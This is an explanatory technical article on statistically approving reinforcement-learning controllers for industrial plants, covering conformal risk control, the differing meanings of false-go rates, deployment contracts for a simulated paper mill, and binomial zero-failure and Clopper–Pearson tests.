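# Conformal risk control and the approval of learned controllers: bounding the chance of a wrong "go"

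## What a false go is and which probabilities can be bounded

A controller is the part of an automated system that reads the sensors and chooses the next action, such as how far to open a valve. Engineers have traditionally designed controllers by hand. The most common is the PID controller, which computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control (MPC) optimises each action using a mathematical model of the process. A learned controller, or policy, is trained, for instance by reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring a higher reward. Nobody can tell from inspecting a trained network what it will do in every situation, so the person responsible for the plant has to decide from a finite number of trials whether to let the policy run. A *false go* is the approval of a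 policy that fails its safety requirement. Statistical methods can bound how often this happens, but "how often" has several meanings, and the resulting numbers can differ by a factor of three or more for the same approval procedure.

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes an early industrial case at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Two valves there control the liquid level and heat use in a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material of synthetic rubber. The plant's distributed control system (the computers that run its ordinary control loops) could not control these valves well, partly because the ambient temperature changed with the weather. More advanced automatic control had also failed, so operators worked the valves by hand. In August 2020 Yokogawa, an automation company, and the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, began a joint project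 to control the valves with a reinforcement-learning policy. They trained the policy on a simulated model of the plant. Operators then typed its suggested settings into the control system while staff refined the model. After that, the policy controlled the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022. A revised version began running that April, and in March 2023, after a field test of almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced an agreement to adopt the system officially.

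Staff at the plant could stop the AI at any time and return to normal operation. During the 35 days, several operators phoned to ask whether they could do so, because the policy was making valve movements they had not thought of. Yokogawa's account does not include a probability that the approval was a mistake. One member of the plant's staff said the policy was 100% reliable, which no finite run of trials can establish. Such decisions are likely to become more common. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of the company's plant control system that supports AI control, on sale from 19 November 2026 with AI functions as standard.

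An approval procedure can return three verdicts. *Go* lets the policy run, *no-go* rejects it, and *abstain* hands control to a fallback controller or a human. The procedure can make two errors: approving an unsafe policy, which is a false go, or rejecting a safe one. A false go is the more serious error. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, a procedure for approving reinforcement-learning policies in continuous industrial processes, point out that a wrong deployment can cause safety violations, while an abstention has only the consequences of using the fallback.

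A procedure that can abstain is harder to judge by one error rate, because it could avoid every false go by always abstaining. The same difficulty arises in medical trials. *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria* describes a design for trials that end in go, pause or stop, with four probabilities to control: a go when the treatment falls short, a stop when it is good, and a pause in each of those cases. For controllers too, a false-go rate means little without the share of policies the procedure approved.

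### Episodes, failure rates and unsafe policies

An *episode* is one complete run of a policy in one scenario, scored as failure or success. In the simulated paper mill of Jang and colleagues, an episode lasts 480 one-minute steps, and the safety constraints require the paper's weight to stay within 2% and its moisture within 1.5% of target. Success depends on the scenario (sensor noise, delays, drifting equipment), so a policy's failure rate is defined only once the scenarios and their frequencies are specified. The *deployment contract*, the written specification for the approval, therefore names a *contract distribution*, a probability distribution over operating scenarios. Jang and colleagues use a mixture of 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions.

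The *failure rate* of a policy, written p, is the probability that it fails an episode whose scenario is drawn from the contract distribution. The contract also sets the highest acceptable failure rate, ε, and a policy is *unsafe* if p is greater than ε. If ε is 5%, a policy with p = 4% is safe, even though it should still fail about 40 times in 1,000 episodes. A policy with p = 6% is unsafe, but it has a 29% chance of completing 20 test episodes without a failure (0.94²⁰). So a failure after approval does not show that the approval was a false go, and a short test record without failures is only weak evidence that the policy is safe.

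### Calibration and the rank argument

Since p is unknown, an approval has to rest on data. One way to get it is to run the policy through many fresh episodes and apply the binomial distribution to the number of failures. Conformal methods instead learn from earlier cases with known outcomes. A *certifier* is a model that uses test results to score how risky a policy is, and a *calibration set* of labelled cases, held back from the certifier's training, shows how far that score can be trusted. The cases can be episodes or whole policies, and the choice matters because the guarantee covers the next case of the same kind. If the cases are policies, a calibration set of 500 means 500 trained policies, each with its own batch of labelled episodes.

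The calibration cases and the next case must be *exchangeable*. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), a work on building controllers from requirements in ordinary language, gives the standard definition that cases are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are too, although they are not independent, since each card dealt changes what remains. If a team trains fifty policies that differ only in their random seeds, those policies are also exchangeable. But if the team submits the one with the best test results for approval, that policy is not exchangeable with a calibration set of policies that nobody picked.

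Exchangeability is enough for *split conformal prediction*, the simplest of the conformal methods. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the proof, which comes down to counting ranks:

- Give each of the n calibration cases a score that grows with the certifier's error on that case. The next case has a score too, as yet unseen.
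- If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable and contain no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1.
- Let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number, where α is the error rate one is willing to accept. Use the k-th smallest calibration score as the threshold.
- The new score stays at or below the threshold exactly when it ranks among the k smallest of all n + 1. That has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

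The "+ 1" matters in small samples. With ten calibration cases and α = 10%, the threshold without it would be the ninth smallest score, and a new score would stay below that with probability 9/11, or 82%. The formula picks the tenth smallest, which raises the probability to 10/11, or 91%. If k is larger than n, no finite threshold works. Avoiding this takes at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases, which is 9 for α = 10% and 99 for α = 1%.

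The argument doesn't assume a particular distribution of scores or a good certifier. A bad certifier produces large errors, which lead to a high threshold and few approvals, but the probability statement still holds. It no longer holds if the certifier has trained on the calibration cases, because its errors on them will tend to be smaller than its error on a new case, and the new score will not be equally likely to take each rank. The method splits the data in two to avoid this.

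Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, trace conformal prediction to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators from the late 1990s onwards. They replace the yes-or-no event "the score exceeded the threshold" with any bounded loss that never rises as the procedure becomes more cautious, and choose the threshold so that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, their method reduces to split conformal prediction. Lindemann and colleagues then surveyed the uses of conformal prediction in control engineering, mostly for predicting trajectories and checking specifications. Using conformal methods to choose and approve policies is recent. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attaches the caution setting to the policy, where it governs the distribution of actions. Jang and colleagues treat each whole policy as one calibration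 case and each approval as the decision to be controlled.

### Four probabilities under one name

A "false-go guarantee of 10%" is ambiguous unless we know what the 10% is a percentage of. Suppose developers submit 1,000 policies, of which 300 are unsafe, and the approval procedure approves 600, of which 60 are unsafe.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Rejected or abstained on | 240 | 160 | 400 |
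| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The 60 false goes give three different rates, depending on the denominator. The *joint false-go rate*, the probability that a submitted policy is both approved and unsafe, is 60 out of 1,000 submissions, or 6%. The *false-go rate among approvals* is 60 out of 600, or 10%, and is what someone standing next to a newly approved machine would want to know. The *false-go rate among unsafe policies* is 60 out of 300, or 20%, and measures how well the procedure catches unsafe policies. The table also shows that achieving these rates meant withholding approval from 160 of the 700 safe policies, or 23%.

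The joint rate is never larger than the other two, because its denominator includes every controller submitted. This makes it the easiest to bound, but also the easiest to misread. Suppose a procedure has a joint bound of 10% and approves 20% of the controllers developers submit. Out of 1,000 controllers it approves 200, and the bound allows 100 false goes, so half of the approved controllers could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. In general, a joint bound α limits the rate among approvals to α divided by the share approved. Limiting that rate to 10% in this example would require a joint bound of 2%. The operator can estimate the share approved by counting approvals.

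The joint bound is also weak when unsafe policies are rare. If 8% of submissions are unsafe, a procedure that approves everything has a joint rate of 8%, which satisfies a 10% bound even though the procedure's rate among unsafe policies is 100%.

Even when the approval rate among unsafe policies is low, many approvals can be false goes if most submissions are unsafe. Suppose 900 of 1,000 submissions are unsafe, and the procedure approves 10% of the unsafe ones and 80% of the safe ones. It then approves 90 unsafe policies and 80 safe ones, so more than half the approvals are false goes. However, bounding the rate among unsafe policies requires no assumption about the population of submissions. A binomial test on a single policy can keep the chance of wrongly approving it below a chosen level, whatever else developers submit. Conformal bounds on the joint rate do require an assumption about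 the population, because their probability is taken over the draw of policies.

The remaining quantity is the chance that an approved controller fails on its next episode. The three false-go rates do not determine it, because they count policies rather than failed episodes. Suppose the approved safe policies in the table fail in 2% of episodes and the approved unsafe ones in 12%. If each of the 600 approved policies runs once, the expected number of failures is 540 × 0.02 + 60 × 0.12 = 18, or 3% of runs. If the unsafe ones instead fail in half of their episodes, the expected number rises to about 41, or 6.8%, while the false-go rates remain at 6%, 10% and 20%.

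A bound on false gos gives only a loose bound on failed episodes, and a bound on failed episodes is even less informative about false gos. With ε = 5%, a joint false-go bound of 10% still allows 14.5% of submissions to be approved and then fail their first episode. This worst case occurs when the procedure approves everything, a tenth of the policies always fail, and the rest fail at exactly the permitted 5%. In the other direction, suppose every submission has a failure rate of 6% and the procedure approves all of them. Only 6% are approved and then fail their first episode, which satisfies a 10% bound on that event, but every approval is a false go.

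Published work mixes these meanings, sometimes within one article. Jang and colleagues define their false-go metric as the fraction of deployed policies that fail, which is a rate among approvals. Their theorem bounds the joint rate, and their formal definition of a deployment contract bounds the chance that a policy is deployed and then fails in a single scenario. In clinical statistics, *A flexible multi-metric Bayesian framework for decision-making* reports a false-go rate of 0% in a simulation where no inferior treatment received a go, so its rate is among bad candidates. Two such figures may have different denominators, so a reader learns little by comparing them without checking.

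Quality control already has separate names for these probabilities. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, study inspectors who accept or reject a batch of goods after examining a sample. A batch conforms if its share of defective items is at or below a limit, which corresponds to ε. In JCGM 106, a guidance document on measurement, the "global consumer's risk" is the joint rate, the probability that a batch is both accepted and nonconforming. The standard ISO 3534-2 instead defines consumer's risk as the probability that a batch is accepted given that it is nonconforming.

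Göb and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. The ISO version is useful for designing a sampling plan, since producers and consumers usually know what defect levels they want to guard against, and plans commonly hold the risk to 5% or 10%. They call it "operationally useless" during an inspection, because the inspector doesn't know the true defect rate it depends on. The inspector can instead use the "specific" risk in JCGM 106, which is the probability that the batch is bad given the measurement obtained, but computing it requires a prior distribution that describes how defect rates vary before any sampling.

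The specific risk differs between approved controllers with different test records, as a small calculation shows. Göb and colleagues suggest a beta distribution with first parameter 1 as a simple prior where defects are rare. If we apply this to controllers and set the second parameter to 19, the average failure rate is 5%, and about 38% of policies exceed a limit of ε = 5%. Under a rule that approves any policy with at most two failures in 60 episodes, an approved policy is unsafe with probability 1.7% if it had no failures, 9.0% if it had one, and 24% if it had two. The false-go rate among approvals averages over these cases, so it overstates the risk of a controller with a clean record and understates the risk of one that only just passed. These figures are reliable only if the prior is. An operator without a record of comparable policies would have to get a prior from expert judgement,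 and other experts might well supply a different one.

### On average, or for the calibration set in hand

The choice of denominator does not determine what the probability averages over. The rank argument treats the calibration set and the next case as jointly random, so the probability is over the draw of all n + 1 data points, as Angelopoulos and colleagues state explicitly. Such a bound is called *marginal*. It describes the long-run result of repeatedly collecting a fresh calibration set, setting a threshold and judging one new case, whereas an operator normally collects one calibration set and keeps it.

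If the calibration set happens to contain few difficult cases, the threshold will be too lenient, and it will stay too lenient for every later case. According to Lindemann and colleagues, when scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, the probability that a new score stays below the threshold, given a fixed calibration set, follows a beta distribution over the possible sets. With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, that distribution implies an average miss rate of exactly 10% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a true miss rate above 10%, and about 6% give one above 15%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation shrinks to about 1 point, but close to half of calibration sets still give a miss rate above 10%.

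The same spread shows up in experiments. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on medical images, where the loss was the fraction of diseased tissue that a model missed and the target was 10%. They split their data at random 1,000 times, each time with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for checking. The loss averaged 9.87%, as the theory promises, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so a fair number of individual splits must have landed above the target. (Part of that spread comes from the limited number of checking images.)

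The stronger alternative is a bound that holds with high probability for the calibration set in hand. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) writes it as one probability inside another: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the miss rate on new cases is at most α. Here δ is the chance of drawing a misleading set. Getting such a bound requires a stricter threshold. With 99 cases and α = 10%, the marginal method uses the 90th smallest score. Using the 95th instead keeps the true miss rate at or below 10% for about 97% of calibration sets, by the same beta distribution.

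The stronger bound needs more data, and how much more depends on the formula. For α = 10%, a marginal bound needs at least 9 calibration cases, while a bound that holds for 95% of calibration sets needs at least 29 using the exact beta distribution. Lindemann and colleagues also give a simpler correction that needs about 170. It is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. The difference hardly matters when the calibration cases are episodes in a fast simulator, but it could determine which guarantee an operator can obtain when each case is a separately trained policy with hundreds of labelled episodes.

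Which of the two is appropriate depends on who carries the risk. A regulator who oversees hundreds of plants, each with its own calibration set, can reasonably work with the average, since lenient and strict thresholds will roughly cancel out across plants. A single plant that judges forty successive policies against one calibration set can't rely on this, because if the threshold is too lenient, it is too lenient for all forty policies.

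## Writing the deployment contract

The deployment contract records the decisions to make before the first test episode runs, such as what counts as a failure, which mix of scenarios to test, and whether the bound must hold for one plant's calibration set or only on average. If these stay open until the results are in, a team can pick the definition of failure or the mix of scenarios that lets its policy pass, and the stated error probability no longer applies.

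Jang and colleagues propose a contract with four entries: the contract distribution, the failure limit ε, the level α and a fallback controller. Their defaults are ε = 0.05, α = 0.10, and a fallback of either PID or robust MPC (a version of MPC that allows for errors in its process model). These entries are a reasonable minimum, but two teams could agree on all four and still reach opposite verdicts on the same policy. The entries don't specify what counts as a failure, how long an episode lasts, which of the false-go probabilities α limits, which policies the guarantee covers, how many episodes the test needs, or what ends the approval.

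### What counts as a failure

Outside the contract itself, Jang and colleagues do define failure, using a score for each episode:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time / episode length)

The tail risk is a conditional value at risk, the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. An episode fails if its score is below 0.8, so the weighted penalties can total at most 0.2 in an episode that passes. As an example, two hypothetical policies run on the simulated paper mill, where an episode lasts 480 minutes. Both have a tail risk of 0.1, and the violation rate in this example is the share of minutes outside the limits. Policy A leaves the limits six times, for 24 minutes each. Policy B leaves them once, for 10 minutes, but then takes most of the episode to settle back at the target.

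| | Minutes outside limits | Recovery time (minutes) | Weighted penalties | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 144 | 24 | 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.01 | 0.81 | success |
| Policy B | 10 | 432 | 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.18 | 0.78 | failure |

Policy A makes off-specification paper for 30% of the episode and still passes, because its fast recovery offsets the violations in the weighted sum. Jang and colleagues chose the weights from domain knowledge and found that changing them by 20% moved the false-go rate by about 1.2 percentage points. This result gives some reassurance about the size of the weights, but any weighted sum lets good performance on one term offset bad performance on another.

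Separate limits avoid this. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, a framework for testing robot arms that pick up and place objects, requires a policy to meet five at once:

- it grasps successfully in at least 92% of trials;
- its average cycle time is at most 1.1 times that of a baseline controller;
- it causes no collisions;
- it drops the object in at most 3% of trials;
- its rate of missed grasps is at most 1.2 times the baseline's.

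Kim also calculates a weighted confidence score from 0 to 100, but a high score can't rescue a policy that has had a collision.

These limits cause a different problem because they apply to test results rather than to the policy's underlying failure rates. A policy that collides in 1% of trials has about a 50% chance of completing 68 trials, the size of Kim's industrial test suite, without a collision. It has almost no chance of completing 1,000. "No collisions" therefore becomes a much stricter requirement as the test gets longer. Limits relative to a baseline also depend on the baseline's results. Kim's scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios, so a limit of 1.2 times its rate of missed grasps is zero, and a new policy would fail if it missed a single grasp.

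For a bound on failure rates, the simplest approach is to count an episode as a failure if it breaks any one of the limits. Some vehicle rules already set yes-or-no conditions of this kind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in urban and rural conditions to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. An engineer can test that condition without weighing it against anything else.

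The contract also has to specify which moisture value to use and how long a violation must last to count. A simulator provides the paper's true moisture at every step, but the real machine provides only a sensor reading. Sensor noise is one of the stresses in Jang and colleagues' scenarios, so a policy could hold the reading on target while the paper is too wet. If one minute outside the limits counts as a violation, a policy that strays at random for one minute in 10,000 will fail 4.7% of its 480-minute episodes, and one that strays for one minute in 5,000 will fail 9.2%. With ε = 5%, the first policy is safe and the second is unsafe, but both are safe if the contract ignores violations shorter than five minutes.

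Episode length has a similar effect. Suppose a policy fails at a constant rate and has an 8% chance of failing within 480 minutes. Its chance of failing within 240 minutes is 4.1%, so halving the episode brings the policy under a limit of ε = 5% without changing its behavior. Short episodes also miss problems that build up slowly, such as sensor drift. A limit stated per episode can also sound stricter than it is. A mill that runs around the clock completes 90 eight-hour episodes in 30 days. A policy exactly at the 5% limit should fail four or five of them, and has a 99% chance of failing at least one.

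### Which scenarios, and how often

Suppose a policy fails in 1% of normal scenarios and 12% of stressful ones. Under the 70/30 mix of Jang and colleagues, its failure rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 12% = 4.3%, which is below ε = 5%. With an even mix it is 6.5%. The rate exceeds ε once stressful scenarios make up more than about 36% of the total. A developer and an operator who agree on how the policy behaves in every scenario could therefore still disagree about whether it is safe, if they expect different shares of stressful scenarios.

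Specifying the share of stressful scenarios isn't enough either, because those scenarios vary in severity. In Jang and colleagues' simulated paper mill, the delay between a command and its effect ranges from 0 to 5 in the simulator's units. Suppose 30% of episodes are stressful, and a policy fails whenever the delay is above 4 and only then. If delays in stressful scenarios are spread evenly over the range, the policy fails in 20% of them, or 6% of all episodes, and is unsafe. If the probability density instead declines linearly over the range, reaching zero at 5, it fails in 4% of stressful scenarios, or 1.2% of all episodes. Both distributions fit the description "30% stress, with delays from 0 to 5".

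Kim's results show a large effect of this kind. A scripted controller on one type of robot arm succeeded in 33% of 10,000 trials spread evenly over the range of conditions, and in 64% of another 10,000 concentrated near the boundary between success and failure. Neither result gives a factory's failure rate, because neither set of trials follows the frequencies of a factory's orders. Tests concentrated on the boundary are good for finding where a policy fails, but the contract requires episodes drawn from the contract distribution.

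Specifying the wrong distribution can lead to more false gos. In the experiments of Jang and colleagues, the rate of false gos rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when conditions shifted 10% away from the contract, and to 19.4% when they shifted 30%. The plant's own records are probably the best source for the mix of conditions, with extra weight on rare conditions if the operator has reason to expect them to become more common. Reporting the failure rates for normal and stressful scenarios separately also helps, because anyone can then recalculate the total for a different mix.

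Rules for automated vehicles have a related concept, the operational design domain. The European Commission defines it as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including restrictions on weather, place and time of day. The manufacturer sets the boundaries, and the vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, fog, light levels and road type. A draft UN regulation would also require manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road characteristics, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

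These definitions specify which conditions are permitted, but not how often each one occurs. That is enough to decide when the vehicle should stop driving itself, but not to calculate a failure rate. A car that struggles in heavy rain has different failure rates in Lisbon and Bergen, even if rain is within its domain in both. A deployment contract therefore needs to specify both the permitted conditions and how often each occurs.

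### What α limits, and for which policies

The contract has to specify which false-go probability α limits. It can't copy Jang and colleagues' formal definition, because that definition limits failed episodes, while their theorem limits the joint false-go rate. An operator who doesn't know what developers will submit may prefer to limit the false-go rate among unsafe policies.

If the procedure relies on a calibration set of policies, the contract should also describe where those policies came from. Jang and colleagues trained about 500, using 18 combinations of training settings and 28 random seeds. Their guarantee is for the next policy from the same process, so it doesn't cover one trained with a new reward function. When they carried their procedure across domains (the second is the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant), the rate of false gos rose to 12–15%.

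The contract should state the number of test episodes because that number determines how good a policy must be to pass. With 60 episodes, a direct test with ε = 5% and a 5% chance of approving a policy right at that limit allows no failures, and a policy with a true failure rate of 1% passes only 55% of the time. With 500 episodes, the test allows 16 failures, and the same policy almost always passes. But the policy from the previous section, which is safe because it fails 4.3% of the time, still passes only 13% of the time. To approve policies that close to the limit, an operator will have to run more episodes or accept a higher ε.

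Finally, the contract should require a record of all earlier attempts, including abandoned ones. If a team submits ten unsafe policies, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

### Simulators, versions and the end of an approval

An approval based on simulated episodes depends on the simulator, so the contract should name the simulator's version and the evidence that it resembles the real system. Kim ran a trained robot model that had succeeded in 97.65% of trials on an academic benchmark in a different simulator on the 68 industrial scenarios, and it failed every time. Kim attributes the gap to the change of simulator. The tasks also appear to differ, which may explain part of the gap, but a contract that promised "a 97% success rate in simulation" would still have been nearly meaningless.

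The contract should also state the limits of its evidence. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a verdict from a simulator learned from data is valid only within a declared range of conditions and up to a declared length of simulation. If the evidence for a simulator covers one hour, it doesn't support a contract with eight-hour episodes.

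The contract should freeze the policy as well as the simulator. Retraining produces a new policy, even if the name stays the same, and changing the software that prepares the sensor readings in effect does too. The European Commission requires an identification number for the software covered by an approval, and the vehicle must be able to show which version was running at each recorded event, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre. The equivalent at a plant would be a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) of the trained network and everything between it and the valves. If the controller is a language model hosted by an outside company, the plant also needs that company to keep the model version fixed.

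Some changes should end the approval, such as a new type of sensor, which is a reason to test again. Others, such as a burst of sensor noise beyond the tested range, should only hand control to the fallback for a while. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which adds rules for cars that park themselves, makes a comparable distinction. A car that only appears to have left its permitted area, for instance because of a brief positioning error, may continue once it has confirmed where it is, but the operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the operating conditions. It is worth deciding in advance which changes belong in which group, because after approval there will be pressure to call every change minor.

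### Who chooses ε and α, and on what grounds

Jang and colleagues offer 0.05 and 0.10 as defaults, without deriving them from costs or accident records. That is fine for an experiment, but a plant or a regulator needs a different reason for each number.

The choice of ε depends on how much harm a failure causes and how often the present controller fails. For automated vehicles, the European Commission treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. It leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, who must take account of accident data where available. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. Showing a rate this low with 95% confidence by test driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. No manufacturer could do this before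 putting a vehicle on the market, which helps explain why the rules combine simulation, track tests, audits and reporting after approval.

The UN rules are even less numerical. UN News (2026) reported that in June 2026 the UN adopted a global regulation requiring automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver's. According to Sidley, the January draft had no quantitative performance requirements and centred on a "safety case", the manufacturer's structured argument that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply the human standard, without presuming that any one approach is better. A parallel UN regulation, under a separate treaty on vehicle approvals, is still pending. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count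 as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

The process industries have a more numerical tradition. One of their standards, IEC 61511, grades protective functions, such as an automatic shutdown when the pressure gets too high, by how often they may fail. In the lowest grade, a function that seldom has to act may fail 1–10% of the times it is needed, and one that acts continuously may have between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Each higher grade is ten times stricter.

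Setting ε = 5% does not meet the lowest grade, even though 5% lies between 1% and 10%. The 1–10% band is for functions that have to act about once a year or less, and a policy at the mill runs three episodes a day. A 5% chance of failure per eight-hour episode is equivalent to about 0.0064 failures per hour, which is about 640 times the upper end of the continuous band. That might be acceptable if a failure means a batch of paper that is too wet, but it is far too high if a failure means an explosion. For hazards like that, the plant should keep a separate protective system that the policy can't override, and the contract should say so.

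The choice of α depends on the costs of the two wrong decisions. Suppose approving a safe policy gains the plant B compared with staying on the fallback, and approving an unsafe one loses it L. If a fraction q of approvals are false gos, the average result per approval is (1 − q)B − qL, which is positive only if q is below B/(B + L). Approvals break even at q = 10% if L is nine times B, and at 1% if L is 99 times B. The operator should aim for a rate below break-even. Because q is the false-go rate among approvals, an operator who relies on a joint bound must divide that bound by the share of policies approved before comparing it with the break-even rate.

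Who should make these choices depends partly on incentives. A developer gains from a high ε and a high α, while the operator, the workers and the neighbours bear most of the harm. EU rules let manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria for automated driving in general, but for automated parking the European Commission has the approval authority set the pass and fail criteria. At a plant, it seems sensible for the people responsible for process safety to set ε and for whoever bears the consequences of a wrong approval to set α. The developers can advise on what is testable, but both numbers should be written down before the developers see any results.

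### A contract for the paper mill

The contract below applies all this to the simulated mill of Jang and colleagues. The limits on weight and moisture, the episode length, the 70/30 mix, the stress ranges, ε, the fallback and the checks on the simulator are theirs. α = 0.10 is also theirs, but here it limits the chance of approving an unsafe policy over two attempts, each with an error probability δ of 0.05. The other entries are illustrative.

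The mill tests each submitted policy directly. The cut-offs come from the binomial distribution. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 3.4% chance of 16 or fewer failures in 500 episodes and a 4.5% chance of 34 or more.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Paper weight more than 2% from target, or moisture more than 1.5% from target, for five consecutive minutes; or any activation of the safety shutdown. One such event fails the episode. |
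| Measurement | True simulated values, once a minute, from the first minute to the last. |
| Episode | One production lot of 480 minutes. |
| Scenarios | 70% normal, 30% stressful. Stressful scenarios draw sensor noise from 0 to 0.15, delay from 0 to 5 and drift from 0 to 0.2, evenly and independently. |
| Failure limit | ε = 0.05 per episode, set by the process safety manager from the present controller's record. |
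| False-go limit | Chance of approving an unsafe policy at most α = 0.10 over the whole approval, whatever the developers submit; δ = 0.05 for each submission. Set by the plant director. |
| Test | 500 new episodes, drawn at random from the scenario mix after the policy is frozen. Results reported separately for normal and stressful scenarios. |
| Verdict | Go with 16 failures or fewer; abstain with 17 to 33; no-go with 34 or more. |
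| Policies covered | Only the submitted policy. A retrained version counts as a new submission. |
| Attempts | Two at most, each with new episodes. The developers attach the results of all earlier tests, including those of abandoned policies. |
| Simulator | Digital twin, release 3.1. Evidence: agreement with production records that its builders had not used, in the distribution of values, their correlation over time and the response to step changes. |
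| Frozen versions | Hashes of the trained network, the sensor processing, the valve interface and the fallback's settings. |
| Fallback | Robust MPC with limits 15% tighter than the policy's, taking over within one control cycle. Its own failure rate on the same 500 scenarios is on file. |
| Protection | The safety shutdown stays active, and the policy cannot change its settings. |
| Temporary handover | Noise, delay or drift outside the tested ranges; loss of a sensor signal. |
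| End of approval | Any change to a frozen version; a new paper grade, sensor type or valve; stressful conditions in more than 35% of lots over 30 days; or 12 months after approval. |

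## Testing one controller directly

Under the paper-mill contract, a policy is approved if it fails at most 16 of 500 new episodes. This is a *direct test*, the simplest way to get a guarantee from finitely many trials. The tester freezes the policy, draws scenarios independently from the contract distribution, runs the policy once in each, and counts the failures. The test needs no certifier or calibration set, and the false-go rate among unsafe policies is at most δ.

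### Tests that allow no failures

A policy with failure rate p completes n independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the policy is unsafe, p is above ε, so this probability is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. A tester who approves only perfect records therefore needs enough episodes to satisfy

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

or, equivalently, n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε). For δ = 0.05, this is roughly 3/ε.

| Episodes needed without a failure | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
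|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.10 | 45 | 230 | 2,302 |
| δ = 0.05 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| δ = 0.01 | 90 | 459 | 4,603 |

Making ε ten times stricter takes about ten times as many episodes, while the same change to δ only doubles the number. A real mill running three episodes a day would need 20 days for 59 episodes, 100 days for 299, and 2.7 years for 2,995. For strict limits, most episodes will usually have to come from a simulator.

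The formula multiplies probabilities, so it is valid only if the episodes are independent. Suppose a plant runs ten episodes a day, and the day's conditions decide whether all ten succeed or all ten fail. Sixty episodes then contain only six independent results. A policy that fails on 6% of days has a 69% chance of succeeding in all sixty episodes, compared with 2.4% if the episodes were independent. A simulator can avoid this by starting every episode from a fresh random state. On a real machine, the tester has to spread the episodes over different days, batches and weather.

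The zero-failure rule also rejects many good policies. With ε = 0.05 and 59 episodes, a policy that fails 3% of the time is safe under the contract but passes only 17% of the time.

### Tests that allow some failures

A longer test can tolerate a few failures without becoming more lenient towards unsafe policies. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which the statisticians C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Suppose a policy fails k of n episodes. For any possible failure rate q, the binomial distribution gives the probability that a policy with that rate would fail k times or fewer. This probability falls as q rises. The upper bound is the value of q at which it has fallen to δ:

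Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k

With k = 0, the left side is just (1 − q)ⁿ, so the zero-failure rule is a special case.

The bound is wrong if it lies below the true failure rate p. This happens only when the failure count k is so low that a policy with rate p would have k or fewer failures with probability less than δ. The chance of getting such a low count is itself less than δ, so the bound is wrong with probability less than δ, whatever p is. The tester approves the policy if the bound is at most ε. An unsafe policy has p > ε, so it is approved only if the bound is wrong, which has probability less than δ.

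With 500 episodes and δ = 0.05, 16 failures give an upper bound of 4.8%, and 17 give just under 5.1%. The cut-off for ε = 5% is therefore 16 failures, even though the observed failure rate is then 3.2%. The table compares three tests with the same ε and δ.

| Episodes | Failures allowed | Approval chance at a true rate of 1% | at 2% | at 3% | just above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 17% | 4.8% |
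| 181 | 4 | 96% | 70% | 37% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 16 | over 99% | 97% | 67% | 3.4% |

All three tests keep the chance of approving an unsafe policy below 5%, so the extra episodes help by reducing the chance of rejecting a good one. If the developers expect a failure rate near 3%, even a 500-episode test will reject a third of such policies, so it makes sense to calculate the rejection rate before starting.

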